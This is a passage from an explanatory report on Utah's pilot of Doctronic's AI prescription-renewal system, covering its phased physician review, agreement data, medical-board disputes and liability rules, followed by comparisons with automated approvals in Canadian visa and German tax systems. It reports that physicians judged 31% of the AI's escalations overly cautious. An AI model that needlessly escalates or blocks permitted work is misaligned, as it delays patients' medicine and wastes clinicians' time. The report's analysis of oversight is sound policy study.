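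This dispute affects how much evidence a company needs before it starts. The FDA authorized IDx's eye system only after an accuracy trial. Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of urgent-care visits, which did not test renewals.

### How a renewal works

The contract lays out the process in order:

1. The patient acknowledges a notice that names the company, discloses that the patient is dealing with generative AI, and explains how the company will use the data and how to complain to the state.
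2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity. This also prevents one person from using several accounts to get extra refills.
3. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
4. The system queries Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a more recent prescription, for example with a different dose, the case goes to a clinician.
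5. The AI interviews the patient in eight parts. It checks the exact drug and dose, the condition being treated, whether the drug is working, side effects, possible interactions with other drugs or supplements, recent changes in health and completion of lab tests, allergies, and related symptoms.
6. The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers. It then either approves the renewal, which goes to the patient's pharmacy once any required review is complete, or escalates the case to a physician.

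If the software can't identify the patient or read the label, it refers the patient to a technical support email address instead of a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, but someone with a worn label might not realize this.

The photo and the Surescripts database help confirm what the patient was prescribed. The interview depends on what the patient knows and remembers, and a patient may not know that their kidneys are failing or may not think to mention taking ibuprofen. Surescripts can't fill most of these gaps, because it records which drugs pharmacies dispensed and doesn't reliably contain lab results, blood pressure readings or hospital notes.

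In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded that human prescribers often lack this information too. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on pharmacy records, and physicians covering for a colleague often approve refill requests with little individual review. But the office conceded that a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and that past test results matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

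The office considered requiring access to each patient's health record or a free telehealth visit. It recommended that Doctronic encourage both but let patients decline, with their reasons recorded. A requirement would be safer for those who complied, but it could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. About 22% of Utah adults had no primary care provider in 2023, according to the memo.

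### Scope limits and the drug list

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, so if a dose has become too high, it can only escalate the case. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and the company also left out injectables and short courses of antibiotics. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. The contract doesn't specify that number, which depends on the drug and the accepted standard of care.

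The signed list contains 192 drugs, though news reports often give 190 or 191. Many, such as melatonin, vitamin E and common allergy pills, are very safe for most people. The list also includes drugs that can do serious harm, such as blood thinners and diabetes pills that can push blood sugar too low.

These limits restrict drugs more than patients. Unlike the rules of Utah's later acne pilot, the Doctronic contract doesn't exclude minors or pregnant patients. The list of renewable drugs includes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug that can seriously harm a fetus, so the system relies on the interview to find out whether a patient is pregnant.

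In its proposal, Doctronic described routine refills as a "lower risk patient encounter" that merits less regulatory scrutiny. Three drugs on the list show how accurate that description is.

Apixaban is a blood thinner used to prevent strokes and blood clots. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that another 90 days of a blood thinner could cause a dangerous bleed if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. A late renewal is also dangerous, because stopping apixaban suddenly raises the risk of a stroke. In May the state's AI office proposed asking patients about bleeding, stroke symptoms, other drugs and upcoming procedures, and referring any positive answer to a physician. It also proposed an initial 30-day supply, a physician visit at about day 90, a physician review twice a year after that, and current lab results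 on file.

Flecainide treats an irregular heartbeat but can also cause a fatal one, particularly in people with other heart disease. An online interview can't detect the early signs that an electrocardiogram would show. The office proposed removing the drug, and by July the state had removed a drug for irregular heartbeats from the list, Perrone reported. Physicians and pharmacists had reviewed the list before launch and had other drugs removed, but left flecainide on it.

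Levothyroxine, which replaces thyroid hormone, comes closest to fitting the label. It stays in the body for a long time, so a few days' delay or a slightly wrong dose does little immediate harm. Over months, however, too much can weaken the bones and disturb the heartbeat, and clinicians need a blood test to check the dose. According to the memo, the list excludes drugs that require routine lab monitoring, but the memo also names thyroid tests among the useful information that pharmacy records lack. The AI must ask whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, but the contract doesn't require it to see the results. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that physicians also use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for checkups. An easy online renewal removes that prompt.

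A previous prescription is evidence that the drug was suitable at the time. The risk of renewing it depends on what has changed since, and for some drugs an interview is a poor way to detect those changes.

### How physician review is supposed to end

The contract has three phases:

- **Phase one:** physicians check every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy (prior review).
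- **Phase two:** physicians check every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it has taken effect (retrospective review).
- **Phase three:** physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month (sampled review), with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

Later descriptions don't match. They include a note by the law firm Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and a letter from the Utah Department of Commerce to the medical licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

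| Source | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, October 2025 | First 250 patients, before issue | Next 1,000 patients, after issue | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026 | First 250 prescriptions in each medication class | AI decides alone | – |
| Dinsmore, undated | First 250 renewals in each drug class | Random sample of about 10% | – |
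| Utah Department of Commerce, April 2026 | Every renewal, before issue | Review soon after issue | Random sample |
| Fierce Healthcare, seven months into the partnership | Every renewal, before issue | 10% sample | Random sample |

The state probably did not change the phases between these accounts. The AI office's director would have to approve any change in writing, and six months after the signing, the state's letter still described the contract's sequence. The press was already reporting the version with 250 per class in January. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, an early report, also described sampling as beginning right after the first 250 refills. The competing versions therefore date from around the launch and may reflect misunderstandings or the company's plans.

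The contract gives only a count of 250 patients for the move to phase two, but in its April letter the state made the move depend on "consistent safety" in phase one. By about then, the state and the company had agreed to collect safety data first and leave economic and public health outcomes for later, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The changes to the drug list began in May.

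Which version applies makes a big difference to safety. Under the contract, the 250 patients could be taking any of 192 drugs. Most would probably be taking the common ones, so the AI could start renewing a rarer drug alone before a physician had checked any cases involving it. If the classes in the press reports are the nine on the drug list, 250 per class would mean 2,250 prior reviews, including 250 for blood thinners.

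Reviewing a 10% sample in phase two would be a much weaker check than the contract's full review. If the AI made five serious mistakes among 1,000 patients, physicians reviewing every case would have a chance to catch all five. A random 10% sample would contain none of them about 59% of the time.

Even a perfect first phase would not prove much about rare errors. If physicians found no serious mistakes in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they found none in 1,250 patients, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, which is a good reason to keep the second phase as written.

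### Monitoring and termination

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician and the AI agreed. The reports also cover complaints and include redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. Patients can also complain directly to the state, so the state doesn't depend entirely on the company to learn about problems.

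The company must report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The contract doesn't require it to follow up with patients, so it may never learn that someone was hospitalized. Unlike the acne pilot's rules, the contract sets no specific deadline for reporting a serious injury and doesn't automatically restore full physician review after one.

Pharmacists can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician, which provides a check just before the patient gets the drug. Pharmacists may know the patient, but they often have no lab results either. Doctronic also uses a language model to review every patient interaction. This covers all cases at low cost, but the reviewing model may share some weaknesses with the system it checks.

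Either the state's AI office or Doctronic can end the contract at any time and for any reason, which ends the company's legal protection. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan is inadequate, the contract is void and the Division can enforce the law as usual. In April, the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state declined because physicians were still reviewing every decision.

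Ending the contract would stop new renewals but would not help patients who already had the wrong drug at home. The system logs every decision, so the company should be able to trace the affected prescriptions. But the contract has no procedure for canceling them or warning patients, although the office can require additional safeguards.

The contract also sets no error rate that would stop the program. It lists benchmarks, such as the AI's approval rate and its agreement rate with physicians, but not the values the system has to reach. There is some case for leaving this to the office's judgment. Nobody had run such a program before, and one fatal mistake matters more than many trivial disagreements, so a single percentage could mislead.

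However, a limit set in advance would make it harder for officials to explain away bad results and let outsiders see when the system had failed. The approval rate is a particularly poor substitute for such a limit, because a system can raise it by approving more requests, including unsafe ones. Physicians in the pilot already rate their disagreements with the AI by risk to the patient, so the state could have set a limit on serious disagreements alone.

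## Results and disputes in the Utah pilot

Because Utah's contract with Doctronic sets no error rate that would stop the program, the first results were open to interpretation. In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months, when physicians checked every decision before a renewal went to a pharmacy. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report percentages without the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 cases, the percentages work out roughly like this:

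| AI's decision | Physicians' judgment | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Physician agreed | 193 |
| | Physician found the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

### Three agreement rates from the same reviews

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. The rate rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either of two physicians accepted it. The second physician reviewed cases in which the first had asked for more information and none that the first had approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

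A rough calculation shows how much the agreement rate depends on the number of approvals required. Suppose a second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first, objected to 9%. Both physicians objected to 3%, so the second would have objected to another 6% that the first had approved. The same reviews would then give an agreement rate of 97% if one approval is enough, 91% for a single physician, and 85% if both must approve.

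Fierce Healthcare attributes the gap between 91% and 97% to expected disagreement between reviewers, which explains part of it. But if physicians had objected at random, two would have objected to the same renewal less than 1% of the time, not 3%. Some of these renewals probably had a real problem that both physicians noticed, unless the second physician was influenced by knowing that the first had objected.

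Utah's AI office says in *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the state's medical board, that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Testing this would require two physicians to review the same ordinary cases separately, but the five-month data include second opinions only on disputed cases. In those cases, the second physician sided with the first about a third of the time.

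The 97% agreement figure also has a more basic limit, because it covers renewals that a physician considered appropriate given what the AI had gathered. When the first physician disagreed, it was because they wanted more information, such as lab results. If a patient's kidneys are failing and nothing in the file shows it, the AI and both physicians can agree on a renewal that harms the patient.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, similarly argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It called for independent studies of whether the system misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for some groups of patients. It also warned about automation bias.

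Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The state called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable". An unnecessary escalation takes up physician time and can delay a patient's medicine, but it is usually easier to correct than an unsafe renewal.

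Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The May agreement rate would then no longer describe the system in use. The additional approvals would also be cases the system had previously classed as doubtful, so errors could be more common among them than among easy ones. A fair test of a tuned system would report results on those cases separately.

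### What nine months of data can show about harm

Later figures come from data that Doctronic reported to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the figures, and the public radio station KUER published them on October 22, 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI about safety concerns.

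The AI therefore completed at most about a quarter of requests, far below the 72% in the May data. The May figure probably covers only the cases the AI assessed, not all requests. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, 600 renewals would mean it assessed about 830. The other 1,500 or so requests would have ended earlier, perhaps because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list.

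If physicians reviewed all of the nearly 600 completed renewals, they found safety concerns in at least 2.2% of them (13 cases). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. If physicians reviewed only some of the renewals, the rate was higher. The 13 concerns are 0.6% of all 2,317 requests, but most requests never led to a renewal that could have been unsafe.

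These were disagreements rather than injuries, and the 13 renewals presumably never reached a pharmacy because a physician had the final say. But in phase two, the patient could receive the drug before a physician reviewed the case. At a rate of 2.2%, 10,000 renewals would include about 220 that two physicians considered unsafe. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said the disagreements reported by then ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings came from Doctronic's own analyses and predate most of the nine-month data.

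Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Statisticians can interpret such a record using the **rule of three**. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A record of no harm in 600 renewals is therefore still compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3/600, or one in 200.

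Even that limit assumes that someone notices and reports every harm, but Doctronic doesn't have to follow up with patients. If only half of all harms were reported, the upper limit would be about 1%, and if only one in five were, it would be 2.5%.

The calculation also treats the renewals as independent, but some patients had several. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". A sample of 600 renewals for 300 people would provide less evidence about how the system handles different patients than 600 renewals for 600 people.

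More important, a physician checked these renewals before they took effect, so the safety record reflects the work of both the AI and the physicians. The 13 disputed cases are better evidence of what the AI would do alone than the absence of reported injuries is.

Serious harm from an ordinary renewal should be rare even without much checking, so the pilot would need to be much larger to measure it. Showing that harm affects fewer than one renewal in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals without an injury. Until then, tests with difficult cases, such as a patient whose blood test rules out a renewal, could reveal more than waiting for injuries.

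The state's own check of the data started late. Nonalgorithmic reports that 10 volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are reviewing the figures. They can judge whether Doctronic's physicians were too lenient, but can't find hospital admissions missing from the company's files unless the state also gives them outside health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that state law requires it to audit participants and that it verifies the key figures.

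Outside security testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

### Phase two and the contract extension

Phase two had not begun by early November 2026, when Tanner reported that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request. The number of renewals is part of the reason. The contract originally required 250 cases in total, but according to the state's FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the AI office has approved the move.

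Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed by the end of September, so at most two groups could have reached 250. If the groups are the drug list's nine categories, the average group would need almost three years to reach 250 at that pace. The FAQ allows the pilot to run for at most three years (an initial 12 months and up to two 12-month extensions), so many groups may never leave phase one unless use grows.

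This change makes the pilot safer, because prior review for blood thinners can no longer end based on experience with cholesterol drugs. It also delays the main experiment. Phase one can show how often physicians agree with the AI, but not whether a service without prior review is safe or saves much physician time.

The state has very likely extended the contract. In late October it still listed October 2026 as the end date in its FAQ and said continuing the pilot would require a decision, but on December 1 Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as running under its sandbox agreement.

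### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter of April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to have medical professionals review such proposals.

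The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. It denied any financial interest in the outcome. It refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was approving every renewal, which it said met the standard of care.

The reply also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and argued that such recommendations may come only from public meetings. This procedural objection may be legally valid, but it doesn't address whether the program is safe.

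The state's safety argument is fairly strong for phase one, because a physician can stop a bad renewal. It will not work for phases two and three, which remove that check. The board's main claim was that renewals require a physician's judgment, and an agreement rate from phase one is only partial evidence against it.

The state largely conceded on consultation. It created a joint working group with the board, and according to the state's FAQ, new proposals now go to that group before approval. In its slides, the AI office asks for the board's help with about 40 proposals. But the board is still advisory and can only object to a pilot, whereas the Division of Professional Licensing can block one because it has to sign each agreement.

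The American College of Physicians asked the board to keep opposing autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective. The board could reasonably accept phase one and still oppose phase two.

### Access to health records

In August 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions published a critique, "When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription", in JAMA Internal Medicine. They wrote that public materials did not show that Doctronic's system had access to a patient's lab results or physician notes, and argued that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

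The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had already considered this problem in its May 6 memorandum. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, but not requiring either. The office argued that the drug list excluded the medicines for which records matter most, that many human prescribers also work without full records, and that the pilot would produce useful data, including on why patients decline to share their records.

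Its first reason conflicts with another part of the same memorandum. The office wanted current lab results for people on apixaban and similar drugs, and regular physician visits for people on long-term prednisone, a steroid. For people on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salt balance, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90. These precautions are sensible, but they show that the list still contained drugs for which an interview and a pharmacy record are not enough.

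The comparison with human prescribers is stronger, but the office had no data on how often physicians make harmful errors when they approve refills with little review, so the office can't show that the AI matches them. Weak review by physicians is also a reason to improve review, especially if software can retrieve records more cheaply than a busy clinic can.

The office was also concerned that a strict requirement would turn some patients away, although a free telehealth appointment would help many of them. The memorandum links failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Pavelle counts being unable to afford the medicine as friction, which a $4 renewal may not solve.

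The state doesn't yet have good evidence that the pilot improves adherence. In its three-month update, the AI office described only anecdotal benefits, such as 24-hour service, support for several languages and convenience for some pharmacists. To find out whether easier renewals prevent missed doses, researchers would need to compare patients who use the service with similar patients who don't.

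It is unclear how much of the May proposal took effect. The slides list improved health-record requirements among the pilot's changes, but the FAQ's list of contract changes includes only the new phase two rule and the removal of the drugs flecainide and butalbital (a sedative in some headache medicines).

### Other criticism in medical journals

A New England Journal of Medicine article by Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen raised concerns about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose health can change quickly, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The article also identified potential benefits in carefully defined settings. The state responds that the AI can't change doses and must escalate complex cases. These limits protect a patient only if the system detects that something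 has changed.

The article also raised the federal questions of FDA review and misbranding. The state says its agreements leave the FDA's authority intact and a licensed physician approves every refill, "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. In phase two, renewals would rely on the protocol, and federal regulators or a court would have to decide whether physicians' advance approval of the protocol is enough.

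In JAMA Health Forum, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello acknowledged that the pilot has meaningful safeguards, including a ban on using patient data for other purposes, Stanford Law School reports. But she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, and warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. This is a practical concern because Doctronic's Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe.

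Utah can modify or cancel the pilot, and it has put Mello on its healthcare AI advisory group, but neither measure guarantees a new test after every important software change. The FDA set a stronger safeguard for IDx-DR by requiring the company to define in advance which changes would need a new submission.

The JAMA Internal Medicine paper argued that automated renewal spreads responsibility among the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. It reported that Doctronic's terms still contained liability limits the state had objected to in May, and also required individual arbitration. According to the state's FAQ, companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance, and each prescription names a responsible physician. If Doctronic's terms have not changed since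 August, they are hard to reconcile with the rule against broad disclaimers.

Bressman argued in Health Affairs that AI systems that work like clinicians need something like a clinical license, based on common standards for when they are ready to practice. Utah is considering that idea. One model in the AI office's slides would combine training evaluated by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The alternatives include keeping AI under physician collaboration and requiring evidence from structured clinical trials.

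### The pilots announced in October 2026

Despite these disputes, Utah expanded the program. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported on October 5 that the new pilots covered prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The state's FAQ now covers five clinical pilots:

| Company | What the AI may do | Examples of limits |
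|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew drugs for chronic conditions | No new drugs or dose changes |
| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs | No benzodiazepines or antipsychotics |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | No controlled substances |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose and treat mild acne | Approved skin treatments only |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients and provide physical therapy exercises | Conservative exercises only |

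Legion's psychiatric pilot has stricter limits on patients than Doctronic's. The Utah Department of Commerce says that Legion's system must immediately escalate anyone who shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects, or who is pregnant. Physicians review the first 250 requests. These triggers are sensible, but the system can act only on signs it detects. A patient who wants a quick refill may not mention suicidal thoughts, and someone who is becoming manic may not recognize it.

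The acne and physical therapy pilots go further than renewals because they involve a new assessment and new treatment. The state has compensated by giving them a narrower scope and clearer rules for reducing review, such as the acne pilot's 95% agreement threshold.

Doctronic's results show why such a rule has to define agreement precisely. Its system would miss that threshold if only the first physician's judgments counted (91%) but pass if approval by either physician were enough (97%). At first, two physicians review each acne prescription, so the strictest measure would count agreement only when both accepted the AI's original decision, before any discussion or correction.

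The state also plans more outside review. According to its FAQ, evaluators approved by the AI office will examine new proposals, and independent auditing firms and academic health organizations will review decision logs and stress-test the safeguards in the acne and physical therapy pilots. This is a clear improvement on relying mainly on company reports, but its value will depend on whether the evaluators can choose which cases to examine, obtain patients' later health records and publish unfavorable findings.

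*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's AI effort. Health systems hold the lab results and hospital records that Doctronic's pilot has lacked. If they share those records with evaluators, the new pilots could produce much better evidence on missed harms.

### Who would pay under the November draft law

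Utah's draft law of November 24 tries to settle some questions about who is responsible when an AI system acts before a clinician reviews its output. It would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. According to Nonalgorithmic, controllers would include the developer and anyone else able to set the system up, limit what it does or switch it off.

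Any one of these parties could have to pay all of an injured patient's damages. Suppose an autonomous renewal injures a patient, a court awards the patient $300,000, and both the developer and a clinic controlled the system. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient could collect the full $300,000 from the clinic. This addresses the concern about responsibility spread over many parties, because the patient would not have to work out each party's share before getting paid.

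The rule would also give hospitals a reason to examine these products carefully, since a hospital that configures a system might count as one of its controllers. But it could discourage cautious hospitals from using even a safe system if they can't bear the risk or find insurance. A hospital might also avoid taking an active role in safety settings for fear of becoming a controller.

These rules would matter for Doctronic mainly after phase one. During phase one, a physician reviews each renewal before it takes effect, so the system doesn't act first and the special rule for controllers would not apply. The draft's presumption in favor of clinicians who follow a wrong output could protect the physician, but it wouldn't protect the developer or a hospital, including for mistakes in selecting, configuring or monitoring the system.

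The draft would also bar the state's sandbox agreements from waiving malpractice liability. This would change little for Doctronic's patients, because the company's agreement already preserves their legal remedies. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, the prohibition covers agreements between companies and the state, so an arbitration clause in a company's terms of service could remain an obstacle.

The draft legislation would require hospitals to document, for every AI tool, which version they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output, whom they notify when it fails and who is legally responsible for it. The state would enforce this through the hospital's license. These records would help investigators trace affected patients after a fault, which a right to sue doesn't do by itself. The draft had no bill number when the state posted it, and legislators could still change any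 of these rules in the 2027 session.

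## Statistics from agencies that automate approvals

Some government agencies have automated approvals on a far larger scale than Utah's prescription renewal pilot. In 2024, German tax offices issued about one in six income tax assessments without an official reading the return.

Agencies often limit such systems to approve-only automation, so an officer decides any application that the machine doesn't approve.

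### Why agencies automate only approvals

A family that wrongly loses health coverage may go without treatment and has to notice and challenge the mistake. Wrongly granting coverage costs the state money but usually leaves the family no worse off. Agencies that automate only approvals therefore have a person review refusals, where a mistake harms the applicant most.

A wrong approval can sometimes harm the person who receives it. In Utah's prescription renewal pilot, the AI also either recommends approval or escalates the request, but a wrong approval can keep a patient on a dangerous drug. Even a wrongly granted benefit can hurt the recipient if the agency later demands the money back, and some agencies have automated those demands too.

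The obvious cost of automating approvals is improper payments. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a US program that at first let applicants certify their own eligibility, made over $100 billion in improper payments, according to AEI's think-tank commentary *Recalling Pandemic Lessons on Self-Certifying Eligibility*. The program's weakness was approving claims without evidence, which is a risk whether a clerk or a computer approves them. A machine that compares claims with reliable records should do better, at least in simple cases. A study of US unemployment insurance, summarized by Digital Government Hub, found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programs but could increase errors in more complex ones.

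Applicants whom the machine doesn't approve may also be worse off. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants are ineligible, and a machine approves 5,000 applications with only 50 mistakes. Of the 5,000 applications left for officers, 1,950 are ineligible, or 39%, compared with 20% before. Most of the remaining applicants still qualify, but an officer who sees nearly twice the share of ineligible applications may become more suspicious of all of them. Whether these applicants also wait longer depends on how the agency uses the time it saves. It can give officers more time for each difficult case or employ fewer officers.

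### Visa applications in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has an explicit approve-only policy. According to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, none of its automated systems can refuse an application or recommend that an officer refuse one. The law appears to allow more, since it permits an electronic system to make "a decision or determination". If so, the department could drop the limit without a change in the law.

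Most of the tools approve only part of an application. **Eligibility** concerns whether a person meets the requirements of the visa or permit, while **admissibility** concerns whether something else, such as a criminal record, bars the person from Canada. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists what each tool may do. Some examples:

| Application | What the machine may approve | Who wrote the rules |
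|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa from overseas | Eligibility only | Officers, with "advanced analytics" |
| Spouse or partner of a resident | Eligibility only | Officers, with "advanced analytics" |
| Work permit extension | Eligibility only | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorization (eTA) | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine (temporary program) | The whole application, in some cases | Officers |

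Only the last two programs delegate the final decision. Both rely entirely on rules that officers wrote, so IRCC has been more willing to automate the final decision when people can read every criterion. But the eTA system, one of the department's broadest delegations, has never needed the algorithmic impact assessment that narrower tools had to pass, because it predates Canada's requirement for one.

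The visitor visa models began in 2018 with online applications from China and India. In January 2022 IRCC updated both and added a third model for all other countries. The models identify routine cases, such as certain applicants whom Canada has approved to visit in the past 10 years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). They approve the eligibility of some of these applicants and sort the remaining files by complexity. This rule is easy to defend, but it favors people who have traveled before over equally honest first-time visitors, who have to wait for an officer.

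An officer still assesses the admissibility of every visitor visa applicant and makes the final decision. IRCC counts the officer's ability to overturn the machine's eligibility finding among its safeguards. This safeguard does not require the officer to check the finding, so an officer who concentrates on admissibility may leave a wrong one in place.

The department rated the system's impact as moderate and reviewed it for discriminatory effects. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the visitor visa project in 2018, but IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* acknowledges that this review does not cover everything in the 2019 federal directive. The 2018 review also can't have tested the models IRCC introduced or updated in 2022.

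IRCC trains officers not to treat the lack of an automated approval as a reason to refuse an application. A separate tool, launched in 2023, uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers confirmed fraud or other misuse. IRCC then uses these patterns to select new applications for verification. It says the deciding officers don't see the tool's output directly, and that a two-step human check reduces the risk of refusing someone merely because the tool flagged their application.

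Outsiders can't easily judge how well these tools work, because the 2026 briefing and the department's list of tools don't include how many applications each tool approves, how often officers overturn an approval, or how refusal rates changed for everyone else. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, people who had been refused or delayed said they had no way to know whether automated sorting had affected their case. The article also describes a University of Toronto study that compared IRCC's impact assessment with thousands of Reddit posts. People who post about their visas are probably more frustrated than most applicants, so the posts are better evidence of confusion than of wrong decisions.

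The program is still growing. In November 2025, IRCC released an assessment of a model that approves the eligibility of routine study permit extensions. Immigration News Canada reported that those applications took an average of 162 days at the time. Researchers can use that figure as a baseline, but a fair test would need separate figures for later waiting times among applicants the model approves and those it leaves to officers.

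### Income tax assessments in Germany

German law has allowed tax assessments without an official's involvement since January 1, 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform. A computer program checks each return for signs that the state might lose tax, such as a type of income or expense the taxpayer has never declared before, or a figure very different from last year's. If it finds none, it can issue the assessment. Otherwise, an official gets a list of points to check and normally checks only those.

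This is close to approve-only automation, because the program mostly either accepts what the taxpayer declared or involves an official. But an assessment can still be unexpectedly unfavorable to the taxpayer. *Desk audit under German tax procedure law* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that tax offices should hear taxpayers before departing significantly from a return to their disadvantage, unless the office relies on figures that an employer, insurer or similar body had to report electronically.

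Accepting a return as filed can also harm someone who forgot to claim a deduction. The German Fiscal Code requires tax offices to consider facts in the taxpayer's favor, but the program's main purpose is to find returns that claim too much. Outsiders can't check whether it also flags returns that claim too little, because the law lets the authorities keep the details secret. Secrecy makes sense because people who knew the thresholds could stay just below them.

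The Fiscal Code, which juris publishes in English, sets four minimum requirements for such a system:

- Officials fully review a sufficient number of randomly selected cases.
- Officials review the cases that the system flags.
- Officials can choose other cases for full review.
- The authorities regularly evaluate whether the system is meeting its goals.

The random checks are the most useful for measuring errors because they include returns that the program would have accepted. They therefore avoid the verification bias of medical screening programs that examine only the people a machine flags.

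The share of German tax assessments that are fully automated is growing, but officials still handle most returns. *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (Bundesregierung, 2025), a federal government answer to members of parliament, put the national share at 12.9% in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024. In the state of Baden-Württemberg it was 18% in 2025. In reply to a question from members of the state parliament, the finance ministry said that no AI was used on these returns (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung*, 2026). Taxpayers there cannot opt out by withholding consent, but they keep the right to object.

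Berlin has gone further, raising its share from 4.4% in 2016 to 25.3% in 2024, according to *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein?* by the city's finance department (Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen, 2025). The 2024 figure ranged from 19.8% in Zehlendorf to 32.9% in Marzahn-Hellersdorf, excluding a new office for international cases (0.3%). Wealthier districts probably have more complicated returns. The department also says that new tax laws often require manual work at first, which slows automation.

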